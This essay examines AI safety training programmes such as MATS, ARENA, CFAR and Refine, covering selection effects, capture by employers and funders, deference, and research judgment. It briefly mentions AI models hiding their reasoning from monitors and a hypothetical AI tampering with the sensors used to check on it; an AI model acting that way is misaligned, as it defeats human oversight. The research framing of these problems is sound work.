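CFAR selected people too. Most of its alumni who joined MIRI already cared about AI safety or knew people at MIRI. But CFAR also admitted many people who wanted to be more organised or less stuck, and there is no reason to expect them to have produced research.

That leaves a real but smaller role for training. ARENA's participants learned to build things they couldn't before, at least several weeks sooner than they would have alone. MATS gave its fellows a mentor, a salary and computing time, and many of their papers would surely not exist in the same form without these. Nobody knows how many of the fellows would have written other papers of similar quality without the programme.

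Neither MATS nor ARENA appears to have run a controlled trial. The only randomised study on either side is CFAR's small one from 2012, which tested its general teaching and not whether that teaching produced researchers.

MATS could get close to a trial with data it already has. In summer 2026 it made offers to roughly 120 applicants and put about 63 more on a waiting list. It could compare how many of those who never got a place and how many of the last 63 people it admitted were working in AI safety two years later. If the figures were 75% and 50%, the gap would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The mentors' preferences would still differ a little between the groups, but the groups may be quite similar because application scores predict performance poorly among the strongest applicants.

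ARENA could run a proper experiment more easily because its own staff choose the participants. It could pick 50 applicants who were good enough, draw lots for 27 places, and follow both groups to learn how much difference the course makes. It would have to turn away some people it would rather have taught.

This evidence suggests that today's programmes supply more people who can start running useful experiments soon after they are hired, but it doesn't show that direct training produces better connectors than the workshops did. MATS and ARENA probably deserve some credit for the larger supply, mostly for speeding up people who were already close to being ready.

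### People who trained and found no post

Published results describe the people who succeeded in much more detail than those who didn't. If a quarter of MATS's pre-2026 alumni are not working in AI safety or security, that is roughly 110 people. Some will have gone back to a degree or discovered that research did not suit them, which is useful to learn early. Others may have looked for a job and failed, but MATS's totals combine the two groups.

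In one count of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, 11% had gone on to another fellowship. For MATS the figure was about 7%. A second fellowship can be a sensible way to learn more or a way to wait for a job.

The problem also affects experienced people who never attend these programmes. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to enter the field. AI safety organisations had been telling people like them for at least a year that the field needed more talent. But most employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 could take on only people who needed hardly any supervision.

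One former software developer described trying and failing to move into AI policy. After five years as a developer, they took a master's degree to help AI researchers and policy-makers understand each other, and wrote a thesis on preparing states for an AI crisis. People in both fields were encouraging, but none of the developer's job applications led to an interview, and they gave up about a year after a government placement ended. This case doesn't involve technical research, and a single case can't show how common such failures are. It does show that a general shortage of talent doesn't guarantee a job for any particular person.

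Applying also takes time. At least 480 people in MATS's empirical track reached the mentors' stage in summer 2026 without getting an offer. If each spent ten hours applying, which is a guess, together they spent the equivalent of more than two years of full-time work.

A participant disappointed by a CFAR workshop lost four days and a fee. Direct training can take months, and ARENA's participants get no salary while they attend. In return, they learn skills that companies outside AI safety will pay for. That makes failure much less damaging for the person, but some of those companies are trying to make AI more capable, which ARENA tries to avoid supporting through its admissions process.

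## Whether direct training avoids ideological capture

ARENA and MATS both try to keep out people who want to make AI more capable, partly by looking at what applicants believe. This screening gives some protection against capture by employers' interests, though not by funders', and makes capture by the organisers' own beliefs more likely.

The recruiting workshops concentrated both risks in one organisation. At AIRCS, MIRI supplied much of the thinking about AI risk, paid the direct costs and had jobs to fill. Direct training spreads these roles over many more organisations, though some of them sell AI.

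### Capture by belief

The argument that direct training avoids ideological capture has three premises: the programmes state their purpose, they judge people by their work, and their applicants arrive already convinced, so the programmes don't need to do the riskiest thing the older workshops did, which was changing how people think.

The premise that direct training is open about its purpose holds up well, since applicants to MATS don't expect the cause neutrality that people valued in CFAR. But applicants who know a programme's purpose may still not hear the best arguments against it.

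The premise about work is true of the exercises but only partly true of admissions. A transformer runs or fails regardless of what its author thinks about AI risk. But MATS scored its summer 2026 applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched its own, and its mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment". The filtering is deliberate. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) explained that MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places such as LessWrong and AI safety chat groups to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. MATS also required background knowledge that MLAB had not asked for. Kidd presented these barriers as a way to avoid training people for capabilities research, work that makes AI more powerful.

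So MATS would find it hard to reduce both dangers at once. If it stopped asking about applicants' views, it would admit more sceptics, but probably also more people who wanted a well-paid job building larger models.

The third premise is true of the programmes themselves, but someone had to convince their applicants first. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) asked 329 people who were doing or considering work on global catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and six people (2%) named MATS. The sample was not representative, and MATS was much smaller in the years the survey mainly covers. Still, the result is consistent with a field in which student groups and career advisers persuade people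 before fellowships train them.

Kidd's own career followed this path. Asked what had mattered most, Kidd ranked a university effective altruism group first, a book on existential risk second, and a 2022 Berkeley workshop called Icecone third, with taking part in MATS lower.

A programme that selects people who already hold a belief can pass it on without examining it. Suppose 200 people take a reading course, which convinces 120 of them if the case for AI risk is strong and 40 if it is weak. A fellowship then picks 30 fellows from those who were convinced. Either way, all 30 agree that the risk is serious, so a fellow can't learn from this agreement whether the case is strong, though it would be easy to mistake it for evidence.

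A defender could reasonably reply that specialised training has to take something for granted, just as medical schools do not ask students to establish that disease exists. A programme that debated every week whether the risk is real would produce little research. But medical students soon meet patients, whereas the worst outcomes that AI safety researchers worry about have not happened. Fellows can observe a model misbehaving in a test, which is real evidence, but sceptics dispute its bearing on a future catastrophe.

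Direct training therefore changes how participants think much less than the old general workshops did, but it selects for agreement at least as strongly.

### Where the alumni work

If employers have captured a training programme, that should show in where its alumni work. In its 2025 invitation, MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked for employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation RAND, Redwood, Apollo and METR, which evaluates AI models. MATS gave only the total, so the figure doesn't show how many worked at AI companies.

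An employer's name is also a poor guide to what someone works on. One person at Anthropic may be testing models for deception while another is making the next model more capable. In an early survey, 1.4% of the MATS alumni who replied said they were working or interning on capabilities, compared with 49% working or interning on alignment or control and 29% researching alignment independently. On a list of early alumni that MATS later corrected, three people described their work as capabilities, and two of them were in pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and it is one of the most central parts of building a more powerful model.

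More recent figures are higher. The person who counted 647 alumni of nine fellowships estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The count was quick and made partly with AI tools, and some of the 30 may have had jobs unrelated to capabilities. In a 2026 discussion, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that its alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles by eight to one. If 75 of every 100 alumni work in safety, about nine work in capabilities. The early survey's figure may be lower because people in capabilities jobs were less willing to respond, or because more alumni have taken such jobs since.

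Nine in a hundred is too many to dismiss as a few odd cases in a programme that screens applicants for their commitment to safety. MATS's paid extension offers some protection against this. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* guesses that it exists partly so that fellows who need to pay rent don't take "the first well-paying capabilities job they come across". The extension gives them time to look for something better, though the companies offering capabilities jobs also offer many of the safety jobs.

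### Who mentors and who pays

An AI company would not have to give MATS any orders to influence it. The influence could build up through ordinary choices:

1. A company's researchers volunteer as mentors and suggest projects they find useful at work.
2. Fellows pick those projects, partly because a reference from a well-known company helps.
3. They become good at the kind of safety work that the company needs, such as monitoring its models.
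4. The company hires some of them, and they return as mentors.

Nobody in this sequence acts in bad faith, and the research may be excellent, but researchers would neglect questions that no company wants to pay for, such as whether it should build its next model at all.

The summer 2026 round of MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the programme's own page. MATS does not publish how many mentors come from each employer. Its notices list Anthropic and Google DeepMind first, but the mentors it listed in 2025 included Shlegeris of Redwood and Hobbhahn of Apollo as well as Krakovna and Nanda of Google DeepMind. The 2026 programme also had streams on policy and the governance of computing power, where fellows can work on limiting what companies do. MATS could easily publish a count of mentors and projects by employer, which would show how far the sequence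 above has gone.

The programmes' funding comes from fewer places than their mentors do. MATS describes itself as philanthropically funded, so AI companies do not pay for it. But 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work, and Bergal's team there gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal names MATS among the team's biggest grantees. Others are BlueDot Impact, whose courses prepare people for MATS, 80,000 Hours, which advertises it, and LISA, where ARENA runs. The team also funds many university groups. A student could join a group, take a course, get careers advice and enter a fellowship, with Coefficient helping to pay for every step.

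The outside funding that fellows once needed for the MATS extension was also not a fully independent check. MATS reported that in 2024 this funding generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, both associated with effective altruism.

Reliance on one funder is not unique to direct training, since Open Philanthropy also supported CFAR for years. Coefficient also does not profit from selling AI. The danger is that an assumption shared by about a dozen grantmakers, such as the 11 members of Bergal's team, will spread through the whole field with little resistance, because the people best placed to notice it depend on their grants.

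The influence of funders and employers may soon be harder to tell apart. One reader of Bergal's essay expected much more money for AI safety to come from Anthropic donors. If those donors' wealth depends on Anthropic's success, they will share some of the employers' interests, however generous their motives.

Some people also hold several positions at once. Kidd is chief executive of MATS, sits on LISA's board, advises other training programmes and recommends grants for the funding platform Manifund. Such programmes still have no independent evaluator. Kidd has said that an independent evaluation would be better than one by the programmes or their funders, and would pay for it if that were not an obvious conflict of interest.

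### The 2023 dispute over growth

People inside the field had begun to worry about capture several years earlier. In March 2023 Lightcone closed the Berkeley office it had opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. About 500 to 600 people had used it, including MATS fellows. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, but money was not the main reason for closing it.

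In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published messages they had written to the office's users. Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, had assumed that the community around AI safety was roughly on track, so helping it grow was good. Habryka had doubted this for some time, and more so after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes.

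Habryka thought worry about AI had sped up its development. People from the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lot of alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research. Habryka suspected researchers gained by presenting their work as both. Many of them also seemed to be trying mainly to make alignment look respectable rather than to solve it.

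Habryka reported that several influential people had asked him to delete posts on LessWrong or threaten their authors, and that none of them had first tried to argue against the posts in public. One subject they objected to was how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment. This is one person's report, but it is some direct evidence of pressure, and the specific requests it describes are close to what capture by employers would look like.

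Habryka was also uneasy that the field had begun to treat skill in machine learning as skill in alignment. People increasingly needed advanced technical knowledge to feel entitled to contribute, and that knowledge brought with it the machine-learning profession's ideas about whom to admire. Habryka admitted that some of this unease might be resentment at seeing old surroundings become more professional.

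Ben Pace, a colleague, complained about careerism. One person Pace interviewed often could not tell newcomers who were interested in a piece of research from those who were working out how to get rewarded, because both asked the same questions. Pace also regretted how MATS fellows had been chosen for their two-and-a-half-month stay, and would have preferred to think with them for four days at something like an AIRCS workshop and then invest in fewer of them. Two years after AIRCS had ended, Pace wanted to use its format as a defence against opportunists. A workshop might well expose someone who was only repeating phrases, but Milchior's experience suggests it can also teach candidates which doubts to keep to themselves.

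Many readers sympathised, but some thought the picture was too dark. One guessed that only 10 to 20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment seem legitimate. A former MATS fellow said that talking to researchers in the office had more than tripled how fast they learned. Commenters also disagreed about how much the community had sped up AI. One guessed five years, while another put the chance of more than ten years at only 3%.

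Two months later Kidd answered three common criticisms of "mass movement building", as people were calling programmes' attempts to expand the field quickly. Kidd replied to the criticism that there were too few jobs by noting that three alumni had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo, that hired others. In response to the concern that fellows deferred to their mentors, Kidd pointed to the fellows' research plans and said that several had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

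The criticism of MATS most relevant to capture was that it would supply people to capabilities research. Kidd answered that most fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have worked in AI anyway. This is probably true, but it leaves out where in AI they would have worked. A fellow who would otherwise have joined an ordinary software firm may use a mentor's reference to join a leading AI company instead.

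Kidd also argued that one more typical MATS fellow in safety was worth five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy gains left and most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". If eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, then by Kidd's estimate MATS does net harm only if that one person does as much damage as 40 to 80 typical capabilities researchers. The person who gave the eight-to-one ratio in 2026 had moved to valuing a safety fellow at closer to 100 capabilities researchers, which would raise the threshold to 800.

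These seemingly comfortable thresholds depend on two judgments that Habryka disputes. The first is that someone in pretraining at Anthropic is comparable to a typical capabilities researcher, such as one working on image generation. Habryka believed that people who think about advanced AI all day are much better than average at bringing it about. The second is that the eight safety researchers do useful work. If six of them achieve nothing, Kidd's original threshold falls to between 10 and 20. That might still be high enough, but nobody has measured either side of the comparison.

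### How the dispute stood in 2026

The case for restraint has weakened since then. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that an influential 2022 memo opposed mass movement building because it would dilute the field's quality, and that AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year without seeming to worry about dilution. MATS has moved to three programmes a year and opened a track for founders. The AI companies' growth is a good reason to think that a small, careful field would have been badly outnumbered, but it does not address Habryka's fear that growth in AI safety was feeding the growth of the companies.

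The phrase "movement building" also acquired a political meaning. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht complained that MATS was now directing young talent into attempts to build a popular movement to pressure politicians. At least one critic therefore thinks MATS is too close to the AI companies' opponents, while others think it is too close to the companies, and both criticisms could be right about different streams.

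Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mainly hosts events. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, whereas 100 or more people had regular access to the old office. Most users pay, and the team found that this made people less sycophantic. Charging is a practical remedy for one form of capture. Guests who pay their own way have less reason to please the host, but few students could afford to pay for MATS in the same way.

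By March 2026, Habryka was also distinguishing more carefully between programmes. In a discussion of Bergal's essay, one reader argued that if efforts to recruit people into AI safety had led to the three big companies, those efforts had probably done more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious, because anyone who counts the companies as a harm must also count the benefit of having a group known for taking the problem seriously for years. Habryka thought some programmes were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. Habryka's rough test was whether a programme mostly puts people where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or where they will be rewarded for helping others understand what is happening.

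Bergal largely agreed with the accounting but was more optimistic about the result. So much money and attention now goes into AI for other reasons that a training programme can do little to speed up AI development, but it can still noticeably increase the small number of people working on the risks. This is the best argument that the danger has shrunk since 2023, but it applies only to the speed of AI development, not to whether companies influence what safety researchers study.

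### Can safety staff change the companies?

Defenders of company jobs reply, more ambitiously, that employees also influence the company. Kidd wrote in 2023 that it was important to get competent safety researchers into new organisations early. If these researchers change what a company does, a programme that sends people there may be reforming the company rather than serving it.

In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka classed all of DeepMind's safety work as an effort to make alignment seem legitimate. He remembered Rohin Shah, a researcher there, saying that most of it was meant to show how hard the problem was and convince colleagues that it was real. Shah agreed that this was a non-trivial part of the work, especially his own, and defended it as worth doing. But he thought it wild to describe everything that way, and listed research on subjects such as supervising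 AI systems and finding out what they know. Habryka did like the effects of one DeepMind project, a collection of cases in which AI systems had followed their instructions literally but in ways nobody wanted.

The exchange is decent evidence that safety staff try to persuade their colleagues rather than just making the company look good, but it doesn't show that they changed the company's decisions. Anthropic is a harder case because its founders came from the same community as its critics. Habryka thought its capabilities work was partly meant to win a "seat at the table" with other companies, a plan that depends on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Another reader found it strange that nobody had mentioned the simpler motive of wanting to build extremely powerful AI before anyone else.

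A commenter in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* argued that the good intentions of people at AI companies matter less than how far the company will go to gain power. The commenter accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to meaningfully push the frontier of AI and of concentrating on automating AI research, and had come to trust Google DeepMind slightly more. If the accusation is fair, Anthropic did what its many committed safety researchers were expected to prevent, though nobody can know what it would have done without them.

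Secrecy makes this question harder to answer. Tan speculated in May 2026 that the companies have alignment findings they can never publish, because doing so would reveal how they train their models. If so, safety staff may be achieving more than outsiders can see, but a researcher trained with philanthropic money would be producing knowledge that only one company can use.

The most convincing evidence of inside influence would be records showing that safety staff brought about a decision that delayed their company's work or cost it money. People can reasonably take a job in the hope of having such influence, but until there is more evidence of this kind, that hope is a weak reason to assume that a training programme has avoided capture by its graduates' employers.

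### Student retreats

Fellowships have taken over the training, but some recruiting still happens at short residential events. Bergal wants more retreats that connect promising students with professionals. Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, argues that retreats make things "feel much more real to people" and lead them to approach their choices more effectively. He thinks MATS is good but can't fully replace retreats, because it reaches somewhat different people at a different stage. Funding is also available. Kairos, which supports university groups and has taken on workshops for young people, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million, according to the forum listing *Building the field of AI safety*.

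In *Are we cooked?* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University student described one of these events, which the AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard held over three days in late March. On the first evening, a speaker from Anthropic asked everyone to write down the probability that AI would kill at least a billion people under various conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. The next day, the student talked and thought about AI from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m.

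| | AIRCS, 2018 to 2020 | Student retreat, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four days in a former bed-and-breakfast on the coast | Three days at a site away from campus |
| Cost to participants | Free, with flights paid | Such events are usually fully paid for |
| Content | About half reasoning techniques, half AI risk | Talks, small groups and one-to-one conversations about AI safety |
| Possible employers present | MIRI, which was assessing some participants | Staff from Anthropic, Redwood and METR, among others |

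The technical programmes have dropped the reasoning classes, along with exercises such as internal double crux and circling that worked on participants' feelings. This removes much of what people later regretted. The programmes still involve isolation, free travel, long nights and the company of admired professionals.

These conditions can change minds without any new argument. The student arrived "very anti-company", and by the end of the first evening was wondering whether it was acceptable for someone with good intentions to work at OpenAI. On the second day, a researcher from Redwood advised being critical of companies but not of the people in them. Yet the student argued with other participants on the bus home, still favoured full regulation, and still planned to go to graduate school. The student was surprised that many researchers also supported regulation, though some seemed to think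 it unrealistic. The retreat did not indoctrinate the student, who went home with more doubts about their own position but with most of their opinions intact.

For a couple of days afterwards the student felt "alone", which they called more reflective than depressing, and learned that others who go to these workshops feel the same. The feeling resembles a milder form of the disorientation that Salamon had tried to help people through at AIRCS. The student had to deal with it around a delayed flight and a class at eight the next morning.

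Earlier events of this kind also worked as informal job interviews. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, told Bergal that a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a Harvard and MIT retreat was probably decisive in his getting the job. Max Nadeau went to a small workshop in 2022, met someone who offered him a teaching post at Redwood's bootcamp, and stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of three days. He now assesses technical AI safety grants at Coefficient. Both men were already interested in AI safety, and both describe gaining an opportunity more than changing their views. But students who hear such stories have a reason to be agreeable at these events.

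Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, described being persuaded more directly. He said that Icecone, the same 2022 workshop that brought Kidd from Australia, convinced him that AI safety was "a big deal". He found the amount spent on each participant "kind of absurd" and took it as a costly signal that the problem was worth his time. The spending was evidence that the organisers were sincere and thought highly of him, but not that they were right about AI.

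Funders have an incentive to overlook that difference. In the essay, Bergal judges retreats mainly by the careers they change. Salamon thought a similar measure had led CFAR to keep whatever persuaded people. Bergal acknowledges that such work can misrepresent ideas, put off potential sympathisers, or empower people who do damage, but expects thoughtful organisers to do much more good than harm. It would be simple to also ask participants, a year later, for the strongest objection they heard at the retreat and who raised it.

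## Whether direct training preserves independent judgment

A programme can be free of capture and still produce people who defer to others instead of thinking for themselves. At a reasoning workshop, this deference usually starts with admiration. Over four days, participants can see that an instructor is quick, kind and perceptive about other people's problems, but they don't have time to check whether the instructor is right about AI. Many will assume that someone with those qualities probably is.

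Fellows are more likely to adopt someone else's research question than someone else's conclusion. A mentor suggests a project in the first weeks, and the fellow has until the end of the programme to produce a result. Asking whether the project matters takes time and may annoy the mentor, who will write the fellow's reference. A fellow can therefore think hard every day about how to answer the question without ever considering whether anyone needs the answer. This is harder to notice than deference at a workshop, because the fellow is obviously reasoning all the time.

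### What deference does to a researcher

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who attended the 2015 summer programme, listed eleven problems with deferring to other people. He accepted that deferring often makes sense, since other people know more than you about many things.

Deference affects the person who defers in several ways. Someone who adopts an opinion without learning the reasons for it can't tell what to do when the facts change. Suppose a fellow believes that reading a model's written reasoning is a good way to catch it misbehaving, because their mentor does. A new experiment then shows that models can hide part of their reasoning. The mentor knows which of the original arguments this weakens, but the fellow can only wait to hear what the mentor thinks. Benson-Tilsen also thought that people find it discouraging to act on a view when they can't see for themselves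 why it is right, and that they stop looking for new information if they are going to defer anyway.

Deference also causes problems for the whole group. One researcher might have evidence that raises the odds of a method working from even to 3 to 1 (a 75% chance), and nine colleagues might adopt the same view because they trust that researcher. A newcomer who asks all ten and treats their answers as independent will multiply the even odds by three ten times and reach 59,049 to 1, when the evidence supports only 3 to 1. The ten will also make the same mistakes at the same time, which defeats the purpose of MATS's effort to support many lines of research.

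People who defer may also copy beliefs that nobody holds. If a leader says something for appearances, followers can take it as a sincere opinion and plan around it. This could easily have happened at AIRCS, where Salamon offered her guesses at Yudkowsky's views and often kept her own to herself. Participants who deferred to her may have adopted opinions that were not hers.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes a possible case involving Yudkowsky himself. His 2022 post, known as "Death with Dignity", conveyed that everyone was almost certain to die soon. His critic thought the post contained no substantial arguments, and could not imagine it having nearly as large an effect if someone else had written it. The inference is reasonable, but some readers already knew Yudkowsky's arguments from elsewhere and may have been responding to those.

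One reader of Benson-Tilsen's list usefully suggested that researchers treat a trusted person's surprising view as a reason to investigate the subject, not as a view to adopt, and that they be most reluctant to defer on the subject they plan to specialise in. Another reader thought that relying on others saves a great deal of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they rely on mainstream thinkers. That is good advice about vaccines, but it is harder to follow in a field whose leading researchers disagree about what the main problems are.

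Benson-Tilsen later also wrote about how to defer well. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he pointed out that people can become experts on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of those they care about. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) advises picking one question every month or year to start learning about properly, and deferring on the rest for now. By this standard, a MATS fellow can reasonably trust others on how to configure a computing cluster, and even on when advanced AI will arrive, but not on the fellow's own research question, because the field is paying the fellow to know that subject better than everyone else.

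### Newcomers and the group's story

Benson-Tilsen linked these dangers to his complaint that newcomers had too little say at CFAR. He wrote that the organisation, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as "authors of the group narrative". A group's narrative is its shared account of its purpose, which problems matter and who understands them.

Suppose someone arrives at a workshop convinced that the main danger from AI is that governments will misuse it. If newcomers help shape the group's views, the argument that follows may change what the group works on. Otherwise, the staff will explain, perhaps kindly, why the group concentrates on something else, and the newcomer will either learn the group's account or leave. Even if the staff are honest and the classes are useful, the group learns nothing from the newcomer, and everyone who remains has one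 more reason to think the matter is settled.

Benson-Tilsen thought CFAR had made several fixes without addressing the underlying problem. Salamon agreed that the problem was hard to patch, and said this was more or less why the restart had taken five years. She hoped the new hobbyist-convention format would help, but said Benson-Tilsen remained mostly pessimistic.

Salamon also suspected that the old workshops had been best for people who passed through briefly and kept other influences in their lives. If she is right, this is a concern for the newer programmes, because someone who goes through several of them in turn can spend well over a year among people who share the same assumptions. She recalled people who felt that their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept working at CFAR or MIRI, and who stayed in jobs that most people would have quit. Someone in that position would find it very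 hard to conclude that the work is a mistake, and a fellow who has given up another career for AI safety may find it almost as hard.

One clear advantage of direct training is that fellows can contradict their teachers with published results that others can check. CFAR's participants could argue with the staff, but they had much less evidence that might settle an argument.

### Looking where the light is

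In December 2024 John Wentworth, a theorist who has mentored at MATS, argued that the field as a whole had lost its judgment. *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with the old joke about a drunk man who drops his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth thought most AI safety researchers were likewise working on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives.

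His first explanation is selection. Two newcomers, Alice and Bob, join a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people have no other reliable way to learn it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a person to judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves into governance. Bob has some small results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him.

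A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 500 newcomers choose hard problems and 500 choose easy ones. In each round of funding, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, and only they continue. After two rounds, five people are still working on hard problems and 320 on easy ones, regardless of which problems are more important.

Wentworth acknowledged that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. So his model supports only the conclusion that the popularity of a line of research is poor evidence that it matters, which is a narrower claim than his title suggests. He linked to other essays for the claim that most current work misses the point, and said he would not defend it again.

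Wentworth's second explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol, another newcomer, starts on Alice's problem and realises that the AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If an AI that guards a vault can alter the camera feed, a theft may look like an ordinary night, and rewarding the AI when the picture looks right won't help. Carol spends a few seconds thinking about how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She might then justify this by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work is only meant to help with the next few generations of AI, which will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thought, people like Carol don't consider the matter at all, because their friends treat the work as useful.

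Wentworth blamed recruitment. He believed the field drew mainly on university effective altruism groups, whose members were typical science and engineering undergraduates without enough technical knowledge to see how to approach the hardest problems. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate, though he had only an undergraduate degree himself, and he wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. By that standard, neither a four-day course in reasoning nor a five-week course in engineering would be enough.

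### Replies to Wentworth

Someone who answered from MATS's perspective said that Wentworth had the facts about recruitment wrong. Only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. The largest sources of applicants were personal recommendations and posts on the social network X, while student groups came sixth. These figures don't show where fellows first became interested in AI safety, which for many people in the field was at a university group.

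Wentworth also did not show that physicists do better. He had met people at ILIAD, a theory conference, who saw ways to tackle the hard problems, but people who attend such a conference have already chosen that kind of work. One reader asked whether anything had come of the conference half a year later. Another thought the work depends less on technical knowledge than on a willingness to stay confused, and noted that Einstein spent about ten years on one question before answering it. Funders would struggle to support such people because for years they look the same as people who are making no progress.

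A physics doctoral student among the readers wanted to contribute but feared that MATS, the only lead they had, would steer them into the work Wentworth criticised. One reader advised going anyway, arguing that a fellow can debate which problems matter with others and drop a useless project when the programme ends. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He thought the programme would use up the student's energy and hope and surround them with pressure to do conventional research, and that $30,000 a year to think alone would be better. A defender of MATS replied that new researchers gain a great deal when mentors and peers attack their ideas, but conceded that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early. The defender hoped to arrange one or two years of funding for some of them to explore.

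Both sides of that exchange are guessing about one person, but another reader, a researcher who had recently stopped trying to produce papers, gave some direct evidence about incentives. They thought that nearly all juniors keep trying for longer than they should, and they would have stopped sooner themselves if they had not depended on short grants, which required visible progress. They still thought that one good paper was well worth having, because it shows employers that the person can do the work.

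#### What experiments can correct

Other critics held that Wentworth had the history backwards, and that theorists had gone wrong for years because nothing could contradict them. One wrote in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that early arguments about AI risk relied on loose analogies, especially with evolution, and on simplified pictures of AI, such as a machine with unlimited computing power. When neural networks began to succeed in the mid-2010s, many of these assumptions turned out not to fit them. This critic thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real systems.

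A defender of theory asked what the experiments predicted about AI far more capable than people, and found the answers unimpressive because they did not address whether such a system would gather resources or resist control. The defender added that assuming unlimited computing power is normal in machine-learning theory too. This is a fair reply about the most extreme risks. An experiment on today's models can show that a theory is wrong about them, but people still have to judge whether the next models will be similar.

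Another critic compared the dispute with an older one about language. For years, some specialists insisted that neural networks only imitated language and that making them larger brought them no closer to real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and at the time nobody could be sure whether a program that wrote a news story about unicorns was a first step or a curiosity. The critic thought interpretability might be in a similar position. Wentworth mostly agreed, and said that interpretability might plausibly solve the central problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. That is a considerable concession, since interpretability is one of the main subjects ARENA teaches.

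Researchers can also persist too long with a hard problem. One reader pointed out that theorists' lists of the hard parts of alignment all differ, so most of the lists must be at least partly wrong. The reader added that several research agendas prominent in 2018 had since made little progress. If that is right, someone who refuses to turn away from a hard problem may spend a decade on one that doesn't matter.

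#### Learning by finishing projects

Defenders of direct training also argue that people acquire judgment by completing research, because a researcher who predicts the results of ten experiments and gets six wrong learns something that discussion couldn't teach. Useful discoveries often begin when someone tries a simple experiment and gets a result they can't explain. One commenter quoted a 2017 argument by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

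This argument is convincing about one part of research taste. People learn how long work takes, which results to distrust and when to give up by finishing a project. They learn much less about whether the question was worth asking, because that may only become clear years later. Someone could finish ten interpretability projects and become an excellent judge of such projects without learning whether interpretability makes AI safer.

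### Attempts to train judgment directly

Some organisers have tried to teach people to find their own questions. The most ambitious attempt was Refine, which Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that programmes such as MATS work like an accelerated PhD. Fellows learn the subject from someone with an established approach and absorb that person's way of describing the problem, so they struggle to imagine a very different one.

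Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Shimi, who studied how science makes progress, acted as a generalist who could find strengths and faults in almost any approach. He looked first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for knowledge of alignment. Five people took part from August to October 2022, with a stipend, travel and housing. They included Linda Linsefors, who had started AI Safety Camp. After two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment, they spent ten weeks repeating a cycle:

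1. A participant developed an idea.
2. Shimi and the participant discussed what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed.
3. If the idea was promising, the participant worked on the questions the discussion had raised.
4. If it was not, the participant wrote up what they had learned and started on another.

Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he judged that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved into field-building, and one felt they needed more skills first. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all five participants said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

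Shimi blamed his own choices. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, so the applicants were alike in many ways. Each participant also lacked at least one quality that independent research demands, such as the ability to generate ideas or tolerate uncertainty. He had wanted to avoid passing on a mentor's assumptions, but the discussions were mostly about two of his own concepts, and he thought he should have had participants look for holes in existing theories instead.

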